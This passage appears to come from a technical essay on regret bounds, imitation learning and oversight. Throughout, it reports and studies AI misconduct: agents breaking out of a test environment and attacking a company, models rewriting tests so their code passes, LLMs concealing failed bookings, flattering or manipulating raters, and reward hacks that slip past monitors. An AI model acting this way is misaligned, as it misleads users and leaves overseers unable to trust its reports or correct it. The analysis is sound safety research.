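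There is stronger evidence of high stakes inside AI companies, where the sketch would apply. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, describes how agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked another company over several days. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so any correction had to wait until somebody noticed, however often the company could retrain.

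A developer may also respond to a serious failure by stopping training. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The low-stakes argument assumes that the system can safely keep running and learning from its mistakes, and OpenAI had decided that this was not yet safe for this run.

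## Guarantees when no honest policy is in the comparator class

Even if mistakes are cheap and training never stops, a regret bound only brings a model close to the best policy in the comparator class. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

learner's total loss = regret + total loss of the best policy in the class

A regret bound limits the first term on the right but not the second. The guarantee is agnostic, meaning it doesn't assume any policy in the class is good.

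### Three policies, none of them honest

Suppose a coding agent repairs faults and reports after each repair whether it worked. Its tests reveal the answer, and 80% of repairs work. A reviewer later tries out every repair, and assigns a loss of 0 to a correct report and 1 to a false one. An honest policy is one that reports what the system has grounds to believe, which here means the test result. It would have no loss, but the comparator class contains only these three policies:

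| Policy | Expected loss over 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| Always report success | 200 |
| Report success or failure at random | 500 |
| Always report failure | 800 |

An agent that always reports success has zero regret and makes about 200 false reports.

If the agent picks one of these policies before each repair, low regret is evidence of dishonesty. Each random report adds 0.3 to its expected regret, and each automatic report of failure adds 0.6. An agent with an expected regret below 30 must therefore have used "always report success" more than 900 times, which produces more than 180 false reports on average. An agent that reported its test results would have a regret of −200. Adding this honest policy to the class would raise the regret of "always report success" from 0 to 200 without changing its reports.

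### Four obstacles to honesty

Training can miss the honest policy for four reasons, and a larger class fixes only one of them.

The model may be unable to represent an honest policy. For example, if the part of the agent that writes reports cannot access the test results, no choice of parameters will make it report them.

Finding the policy may take too much computation, even if the data contain all the necessary information, as in the noisy parity problem.

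The learner may never try the honest policy. If the agent discloses a failure in any given report with a probability of one in a million, it has a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 reports. Exploration hacking, which the debate safety case sketch has to rule out, would have the same effect.

Finally, the honest policy may have a higher measured loss, meaning the loss that the overseer assigns. Suppose the reviewer assigns a loss of 0.3 to every report of failure, because the task remains unfinished, and catches only a quarter of false reports of success. After a failed repair, an honest report then has a loss of 0.3 and a false one has an expected loss of 0.25. Over 1,000 reports, the expected total loss is 60 for the honest policy and 50 for "always report success".

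| Obstacle | Regret of "always report success" | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't represent honesty | 0 | A different model or more inputs |
| Honesty takes too long to find | 200 | A better training method |
| The learner never tries honesty | 200 | Demonstrations or forced exploration |
| Honesty has a higher measured loss | 0 | More accurate review |

A small enough regret bound would rule out the dishonest policy when its regret is 200, but training does not achieve that bound. When its regret is 0, the agent can satisfy any regret bound and still be dishonest.

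### What a larger class costs

If the class lacks an honest policy, the designer can enlarge it. For a finite class of N policies, Hedge's regret grows with √(ln N). This bound is uninformative for infinite classes, but many of them are still learnable, and their Littlestone dimension determines the lowest regret a learner can achieve.

The Littlestone dimension d of a policy class is defined by a game in which, each round, an opponent chooses a case and two possible answers, and may then declare either answer correct. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which, whichever answers the opponent declares correct, some policy in the class agrees with all of them. The opponent can therefore make a deterministic learner wrong in all d rounds, even though some policy in the class is right in all of them.

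The dimension can be much smaller than the number of policies in the class. If each policy reports success for every client except one, the dimension is 1 however many clients there are, because only one policy remains once the opponent has confirmed an exception. If each policy instead reports failure when the share of failing tests exceeds its own cut-off, the dimension is 19 for a million possible cut-offs, because the opponent can repeatedly halve the set of remaining policies. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can do this forever, so the dimension is infinite and worst-case regret grows linearly.

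If some policy in the class is always right, the best deterministic learner makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that this exact result does not carry over to agnostic learning. The best possible regret in the agnostic setting is of order √(dT). Earlier work proved this for questions with two possible answers, and *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) extended it to any number of answers, even infinitely many.

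The argument starts with an algorithm for the case where some policy is perfect. The algorithm keeps every policy that fits the answers so far and predicts the answer that, if correct, would leave the set with the largest dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the remaining set, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

If no policy in the class is perfect, this algorithm could discard the best one after it errs once. An earlier method avoids this by running many copies of the algorithm, one for every set of at most d rounds. Each copy updates only in its own rounds. For any policy in the class, some copy updates in exactly those rounds where the policy is right and the copy is wrong, so that copy makes at most d more mistakes than the policy. Running Hedge over all the copies gives a regret of order √(dT log(T/d)). With d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, there are 10,001 copies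 and the regret bound is about 216. Ashkezari and Ben-David build on this method and remove the logarithm. The earlier proof relied on a single copy coming close to each policy, while they show that a substantial share of the copies does.

Longer reasoning need not make the class much harder to learn. For a model that produces its answer in M steps, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a regret bound that grows with √(log M) once M is large. Increasing M from a thousand to a million raises this bound by about 40%.

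A larger class is more likely to contain a good policy, but it takes longer to learn. The table shows the guaranteed total loss for three classes, ignoring constants.

| Dimension | Error rate of the best policy | Loss over 10,000 rounds | Loss over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,100 | 201,000 |
| 100 | 5% | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 5,010 | 51,000 |

The class with a nearly perfect policy has the worst guarantee over 10,000 rounds and the best over a million. A developer with little feedback may therefore get a better guarantee from a class with no honest policy.

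### Why it is harder to compare ways of acting

These results are about predictions, where the correct answer reveals the loss of every policy in the class. When a system acts over several steps, we learn little from the outcome about policies that would have acted differently. So, according to *Online guarantees and AI control*, regret is logarithmic in the size of the class if we can evaluate policies without using them, and typically linear if we have to try each one.

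*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for tasks with episodes of H steps. The learner doesn't know how the environment works and has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the class. Each policy's reward is calculated over the states that the policy itself would reach, as in policy regret, and the environment resets after every episode.

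For some classes the number of episodes required is of order

min(A^H, N, SA) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, N the number of policies and S the number of states. Each term in the minimum corresponds to a way of learning. The learner can take random actions and wait for useful sequences, try every policy, or learn about every action in every state. With 20 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and very many policies and states, it needs about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants. By comparison, choosing among a million prediction rules to the same accuracy takes about 1,400 labelled examples.

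Some classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues measure the difficulty of a class by its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies, taken together, can reach at any one step of any deterministic environment.

If every policy takes a default action except in one state, the capacity is only H + 1 for a task of H steps, or 21 when H is 20. If the class instead contains every policy and there are enough states, the capacity for 20 steps is 2^20, about a million. A large capacity makes learning slow because the environment may give a reward at only one state-action pair. Each episode visits one pair per step, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Honesty could be hard to learn in this way if users reward it only after 20 consecutive honest decisions.

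With a simulator that can restart from any state, a class is learnable in a reasonable number of samples exactly when its spanning capacity is small. In ordinary interaction, a small capacity isn't enough. Jia and colleagues construct environments with a huge number of combination locks, where the learner meets one at random in each episode. The learner would have to return to a lock to learn its combination, but it almost never sees the same lock twice. They prove that learning is feasible if the capacity is small and the policies differ from a small core set in only a few states.

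A deployed model is the harder case because, without an accurate simulator of the customer, a company can't go back to the moment before a bad answer and try a different one.

### Learning from an honest expert

Demonstrations can make this search unnecessary. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the learner trains to choose the same actions. If the expert is honest, a good imitator should be honest too.

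But small errors in imitation can compound. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, its chance of making a mistake is up to about Tε. A mistake can lead to situations that the expert never encountered, where the learner may incur a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Its expected total loss can therefore exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, which is 10 when T = 100 and ε = 0.001.

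*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra loss is at most uTε if ε is instead the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 5, the extra loss in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. The proof replaces the expert's actions with the learner's one step at a time, as in the performance difference lemma.

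Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains on the learner's own situations:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert what it would have done in each situation that the policy reached.
3. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.
4. At the end, keep the policy that did best on validation data.

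Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the car can fall off the track. For a policy trained only on recordings of a human player, more data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained on recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

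#### What the best imitator is measured on

DAgger is a version of follow-the-leader, which can fail badly in general but has low regret when the loss is strongly convex. After enough rounds of training, one of the policies satisfies

total loss ≤ expert's total loss + uTε_N + a constant

The class term ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves over all N training rounds, measured in the situations the learner's own policies reached. It therefore has the same flaw as the baseline in external regret.

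For example, suppose one policy in the class copies the expert perfectly in clean code but makes errors half the time in messy code, and no other policy does better in messy code. If the learner's policies spend 40% of their time in messy code, then ε_N is 0.2. But the expert always keeps the code clean. If this policy had worked alone from the start, it would have done the same and made no errors, so a large class term does not show that every policy in the class is bad.

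The guarantee's other weakness is its dependence on u. In the archive example, no expert can restore the only copy once the agent has deleted it, so u grows in proportion to T. The guarantee is then no better than the one for training on recordings.

#### When the expert is in the class

For years, researchers took the T² in the first bound as a reason to train interactively. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that recordings are often enough if the class contains the expert's policy. The learner has to maximise the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, which is how developers usually train language models on text. The older analysis counted disagreements instead, which loses information.

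For an expert that never randomises, and losses of at most 1 per step, the extra loss over T steps is then at most

8T ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of policies and n is the number of recordings. For 100 steps, a thousand policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.85. It is linear in T because the proof considers whole runs. The chance that the learner and the expert ever disagree during a run is the same whether one follows the learner's run or the expert's, so moving to the learner's situations adds no further error.

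Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the class, interactive training can't improve on this rate. Interactive training can still help if the learner uses a separate policy for every step, but most practical systems use the same parameters throughout. If the expert randomises, the number of recordings may have to grow as T², even with interactive training.

#### When the expert is not quite in the class

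The picture changes again if the best policy in the class is only close to the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and look for guarantees of the form

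learned model's error ≤ C × best model's error + a term that shrinks with more data

In an ordinary regret bound, C is 1. For standard next-token training, C grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, H. Suppose the best model in the class has an error of 0.0001 and the texts are 1,000 tokens long. The trained model's error can then be about 0.1, ignoring constants. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the best model's texts score at most 0.01 below the real ones on average, while the trained model's texts are only guaranteed to score within about 0.32 of them.

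This happens even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that sums per-token losses, including interactive methods such as DAgger, can avoid a factor of order H. Other methods can keep C constant, but the known ones are impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better in general, even for a simple family of models.

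A class with a nearly honest policy therefore supports a much weaker guarantee than a class with an honest one. Rohatgi and colleagues note that such gaps arise when a model has too little capacity or when the expert relies on information that the learner lacks. Both are likely when people demonstrate honest answers using experience that never appears in the model's input.

### Failing every important question

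Even if an honest policy is in the class, low regret does not guarantee that the learner performs well on important questions. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor that does at least as well overall as any human. It also predicts some trivial details that look random to people, and each one it gets right offsets a wrong answer to an important question.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are important. On those, the best human is always right and the predictor is always wrong. On the other 9,900, the best human is right half the time and the predictor is always right.

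| Policy | Loss on trivial questions | Loss on important questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 |
| Predictor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Predictor, with the human's answers to important questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the human, the predictor has a regret of −4,850, although it fails every question that matters.

As a remedy, Christiano suggests a comparator class that contains every simple modification of the predictor itself, such as any strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. The policy in the last row is one such modification. The predictor's success on trivial questions no longer offsets its failures, because the modified version also succeeds on those questions. The predictor's regret against this version is 100.

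That may still be too small to count as a violation. Hedge's regret bound for two comparators over 10,000 rounds is 118, so a predictor with the same bound could fail all 100 important questions. If there were 1,000 of them, it could fail at most 118. The remedy is therefore useful only when the number of important questions is large compared with the regret bound and the human can recognise them.

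The class also changes whenever the predictor does, so a designer can't write it down in advance. Online learning theory can handle some classes like this. For example, swap regret compares a learner with versions of itself that replace every use of one action with another, and algorithms with sublinear swap regret exist. But the set of all strategies open to a human with an AI adviser is far larger and less well defined. Christiano himself calls the approach "unsatisfying".

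### How good is the best policy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected in a discussion with Christiano that people care about a model's absolute performance, so a safety argument must also show how good the best policy in the class is.

Christiano agreed. When he says that a model can learn a task, he means that it does about as well as some set of policies that includes one that performs the task. He does not specify this set, so the argument needs other evidence that it includes such a policy. He proposed two sources:

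- Developers could test in advance whether models can do certain concrete tasks whose difficulty doesn't increase as models become more capable.
- If a model is capable enough to have a large effect on the world, it should also be capable of the work needed to keep it safe, provided that this work is not much harder.

The second argument depends on its proviso. A coding agent that can repair complex faults is clearly capable, but training may not as easily produce an agent that reports honestly on those repairs. Developers can test this on repairs they can check, but they most need honest reports on the others.

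Dai also pointed out that a model may leave part of its permitted regret unused during training. If its regret is 1,000 below the bound when training ends, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Christiano replied that he needed only good average performance over a long sequence. In his plan, the model repeatedly searches for flaws in another model, so failing 10% of the time wastes only 10% of the searches. He agreed that if the inputs change after deployment, the model may need more feedback from people, who work more slowly than an AI.

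### The human simulator

Even when an honest policy is in the class, people may have no data that favour it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of a camera, the picture looks normal to a person, but the AI's internal calculations may represent the theft.

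The developers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" Two of the policies that it could learn are:

- The **direct translator** answers according to what the AI's internal calculations represent. This is the honest policy.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and gives that answer.

Suppose people label the answers to 10,000 training questions and get 100 wrong because of misleading camera footage. The human simulator reproduces those errors and has no loss, while the direct translator gives the true answers and has a loss of 100.

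| Training labels | Loss of direct translator | Loss of human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong labels | 100 | 0 |
| Only correct labels | 0 | 0 |

If the developers could remove every question on which people are mistaken, both policies would have zero loss and zero regret. Training could then produce either one, depending on which is easier to learn. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that this could be the human simulator, because a direct translator has to convert the AI's representation of the world into human concepts. They consider penalizing complexity and computation time, but describe cases in which training would still produce the human simulator.

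Neither a larger comparator class nor Christiano's class of modifications helps here, because replacing the human simulator's answers with the direct translator's never lowers the measured loss. The human simulator therefore has no regret against that modification. Imitation learning has the same difficulty, because demonstrations show what the demonstrator believes. A perfect imitator of an honest but mistaken expert would repeat the expert's mistakes even if its own calculations represented the truth.

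*Online guarantees and AI control* describes a similar problem with systems that train only on questions people can answer. Such a system may learn to give people's answers instead of correct ones. Testing which it has learned requires data on which the two differ, and if anyone can produce that data, developers can also train on it.

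## When the learner can change how it is judged

The human simulator gives the answers that people already believe. A learner may also lower its measured loss by changing what people believe, which people judge it, or how a computer records their scores. Policy regret includes every reaction of the environment, so it treats a lower loss from a less critical reviewer the same as a lower loss from cleaner code.

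### An overseer with a state

We can model this as an online Markov decision process in which the overseer has a state θ_t in round t. For a human reviewer, the state might include how strict, well informed and attentive they are. The measured loss m(a, θ_t) depends on the learner's action a and this state, while the true loss v(a) depends only on the action. The action also influences the next state, θ_{t+1}.

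*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) develops a general model in which an AI system can influence the human's reward function, so the same event can score differently afterwards. A fixed true loss avoids the hard question of which preferences should count once the system has changed them. The paper compares eight possible answers and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

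Our second recurring example has a fixed true loss. In each round, an assistant makes an honest or flattering comment on a customer's business plan, and the customer rates the comment. The customer is lenient in the round after a flattering comment and strict otherwise.

| Customer | Measured loss of honesty | Measured loss of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.15 |

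The true loss is 0.3 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, whatever the customer's mood. The measured loss is 0.1 lower for the honest answer in both rows, but always flattering gives a measured loss of 0.15 per round after the first, compared with 0.3 for always being honest.

The next table gives expected totals over 1,000 rounds. The comparators are the two constant actions, and both regrets use the measured loss. Hedge and MDP-E, which runs Hedge on long-run values instead of immediate losses, use the same learning rate as in the patch example.

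| Learner | Measured loss | External regret | Policy regret | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Always flatters | 150 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| Hedge | 273 | 18 | 123 | 354 |
| MDP-E | 169 | 88 | 19 | 563 |

Each flattering answer adds 0.1 to external regret, so a learner with low external regret is honest in nearly every round. Each honest answer adds 0.15 to policy regret, because it lowers the loss by 0.1 in the current round but leaves the next round's loss 0.25 higher than flattery would have. To keep its policy regret below 15, a learner can give only about 100 honest answers in 1,000 rounds.

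In the patch example, policy regret favoured the right action and external regret the wrong one. Here the reverse is true, although the two examples have the same structure. A fix and a flattering answer both measure 0.1 worse than the alternative in the current round, and they lower the next round's loss by 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. A learner that sees only measured losses cannot tell whether the code has improved or the reviewer's standards have dropped. Any method that learns from those losses to accept a higher loss now for cleaner code later can therefore also learn to accept one for a more lenient customer. Holding each action for two rounds made fixing look better than patching. With a strict customer, two honest answers average a loss of 0.30 and two flattering ones average 0.275, so the same method favours flattery.

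This happens because we calculated policy regret from measured losses. If we used true losses instead, constant flattery would have a regret of 300 and constant honesty would have none.

### Changing the audience or the record

In the flattery example, measured loss falls because the customer's standards change. It can also fall without any change in standards if dissatisfied people stop giving feedback. Suppose every user of a service gives an honest answer a loss of 0.3, while 60% give flattery a loss of 0.5 and the other 40% give it 0.1. Flattery's average loss is 0.34, so external regret favours honesty. If the 60% leave, flattery's average loss drops to 0.1, and external regret then favours flattery too.

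*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) models users who choose among several platforms, partly out of habit and partly based on quality. Each platform learns only from the users who chose it.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. On 160 new questions that divide the two parties, the copies gave different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five runs. In every run, the differences followed party lines on average. With a model smaller than these three, drawing all the feedback from the general population reduced disagreement from 32% to 4%.

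Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test and don't claim that real audiences are so divided. They also never trained two copies on the same audience, so some of the disagreement may be random, although chance would not explain its consistent direction. The experiment shows that the audience changes the model. In an earlier study, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, which is evidence that models also attract different audiences. The full loop, in which models attract different users and then drift further apart, has so far appeared only in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation.

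A learner could also tamper with the recorded scores instead of influencing the overseers who give them. Suppose tampering has a measured loss of 1 in the first round and sets every later loss to 0, while honest work has a loss of 0.3 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, an honest learner has a policy regret of 299 relative to a policy that tampers in the first round. Tampering resembles a trap in reverse, because a single action permanently lowers the measured loss. The honest learner's external regret is zero because, on its own history, tampering in any round would have had a measured loss 0.7 higher than honest work.

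That protection disappears if tampering increases the learner's reward in the same round. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies such a case by deliberately giving a model write access to the tests that score its code. The model learned to alter the tests so that they passed whether or not its solution was correct. This shows what training can produce when a model has that access, but not how often developers grant it by accident.

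### Can training on single exchanges remove the incentive?

Developers often train models on single exchanges, with no credit for later scores. One might expect such a model to ignore any future benefit from making its overseer more lenient. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, even though acting on it would improve performance.

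In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. This is the same structure as in the patch and flattery examples, but here the experimenters want the learner to ignore the future, so it passes if it defects. Learners trained by a basic method on the current reward alone almost always passed.

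Two changes to the training made learners fail. The first was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and gets copied. This can happen even if no individual learner looks ahead.

The second was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, yet in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its data on cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher.

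We can reproduce this error with the flattery example. Suppose an assistant repeats its previous kind of answer in 90% of rounds and compares the average measured loss of each kind:

Flattery: 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.175

Honesty: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275

Honesty scores better than flattery with both strict and lenient customers, yet flattery looks better by 0.1. The comparison is wrong whenever the assistant repeats itself more than 70% of the time. An algorithm with a proven bound on external regret avoids this error because it estimates what both actions would have lost in every round, which training on single exchanges does not guarantee.

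Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence people, so it shows only that selection among learners can increase that influence.

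Companies also select among models. Suppose a developer trains two assistants on single exchanges, gives each to a separate group of users for a month, and releases the one with the better ratings. If one assistant flatters its users and they become lenient, its measured loss might be 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the honest one. The developer then releases the flattering assistant, even though training never took later exchanges into account.

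### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) alternated between having a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users and training it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice about a risky choice, and political questions.

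Within a few repetitions, the model learned to encourage users' destructive plans, conceal failed bookings, and agree with extreme political views, although it had already had safety training. In the therapy setting, it learned harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour. It identified those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model shifted from open lies to subtler steering. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason, often showed no change in the trained models.

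Most of this doesn't require an overseer whose state changes. Each therapy or political conversation consists of a single reply, so the model benefited from preferences that the simulated users already had. In the advice setting, which is closer to the flattery example, encouragement makes a user more likely to take the risk, and the pleasant experience then raises the user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues built that reaction into the simulation and describe the setup as unrealistic.

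Meta ran a comparable experiment on real users, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of Llama 3, giving fixed weights to helpfulness and safety and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to a prediction of whether users would respond with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. It then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

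| Weight | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when the user had given no sign of leaving. The absolute effect was small, because only about one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with. The model may have only learned what its users already liked, so the study doesn't show that the model changed their standards.

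However, Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with users returning in the second week, and they suggest blocking the release of any model with a lower predicted rate of hearts. This rule would select among models in the way described above, favoring a version that made its users more willing to give hearts, even if training rewarded only single messages.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies language models trained with a reward based only on how far they shifted a person's beliefs. The models became substantially more likely to use misaligned strategies, including fabrication. The reward did not distinguish sound arguments from deceptive ones.

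### Whether people become more lenient

External regret favours honesty in the flattery example because a strict customer rates flattery worse. Real users often rate flattery better straight away, and when they do, both kinds of regret favour it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

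More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated the baseline assistant highest, above both sycophantic versions, with 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. An assistant with an objective persona got 3.76 and 3.73.

Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the model after the conversation had already affected their view of the conflict. Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control*, discussed earlier, distinguishes two guarantees for cases where an action can change the scoring function before anyone applies it. The first compares all actions under one fixed scoring function. The second scores each action with the function that would result from taking it.

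Suppose flattery makes the customer lenient within the same round. Honesty's loss is still 0.1 lower under any fixed standard, strict or lenient. But if each answer is judged by the standard it creates, the loss is 0.15 for flattery and 0.3 for honesty. Christiano thinks guarantees with a fixed scoring function are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI. A rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, can reflect only the loss after that answer has affected the customer's standard. A person who compares an honest and a flattering answer side by side applies the same standard to both, although the flattery may still sway the comparison.

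Two long trials suggest that users' ratings do not simply become more generous over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between warm and cold versions.

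Participants with the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. So people can become more attached to a model while rating it less highly.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants who used a sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it, but their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. They became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the model as from friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral model. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three styles of assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

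These results fit a change in who gives feedback better than a change in people's standards, since people who like flattery return more and rate more often. But neither trial tests the key assumption of the flattery example, that flattered people later judge an honest answer more leniently. To test it, researchers would have to have participants use a flattering assistant for some weeks and then ask them to rate an honest one.

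Developers may not notice if paid raters' standards change. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to spot that experimenters had swapped their stated preferences, and the usual checks on reward models did not reveal the resulting errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether raters' judgements shift with their condition as they work, and proposes an audit. Neither paper shows that a model has caused such a change.

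### What released models do

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models, all from 2025 or earlier, affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that sycophancy often increases when developers train a model on human preferences, and traces this to flaws in the feedback.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it agreed with them too much. The paper finds that models are more sycophantic when they work in loops of feedback and revision than when they give a single answer, and that the increase is sometimes larger in more capable models.

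Developers have also documented reward hacking in their own recent frontier models, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. In the paper's experiments, penalties stopped the hacks that a monitor could detect, but models still learned the ones it missed.

None of these studies shows that a released model flatters people to make their later ratings more lenient. A model that had only learned to please its current raters would behave the same way, and this simpler explanation accounts for the evidence so far.

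### Longer horizons and memory

A learner that counts future scores has more reason to influence its overseer. In the flattery example, flattering the overseer adds 0.1 to the current round's loss and takes 0.25 off the next round's, so the learner benefits if it gives the next round's loss more than 40% of the weight of the current one. Looking further ahead makes no difference, because the leniency lasts only one round.

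The horizon matters more if leniency builds slowly. Suppose each flattering answer lowers the measured loss by 0.01 in each of the next 25 rounds. Constant flattery still leads to a measured loss of 0.15 per round. But if the learner counts only the next five rounds, the total reduction is 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that flattery adds to the loss, so it answers honestly. It starts to flatter when it counts more than ten rounds.

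There is little direct evidence on this. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute that result to unstable training, so it doesn't show that long horizons are safe.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on what the developer measures. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models scored 11 points higher on engagement in the first session but only about 7 points higher on average over the month. Training on the monthly ratings would reward warmth less than training on first impressions, but training on attachment or return visits could reward it more. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, points out that retention goals and usage-based pricing already favour agreeable models, whatever the training objective.

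*Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current training for considering only people's immediate preferences and ignoring how those preferences may deteriorate. It proposes using long-term measurements of users as training feedback. This would penalise a model for harm that appears late, but it would also give the model credit for changing people. If the measurements are the users' own ratings, the model could raise them by making the users easier to please.

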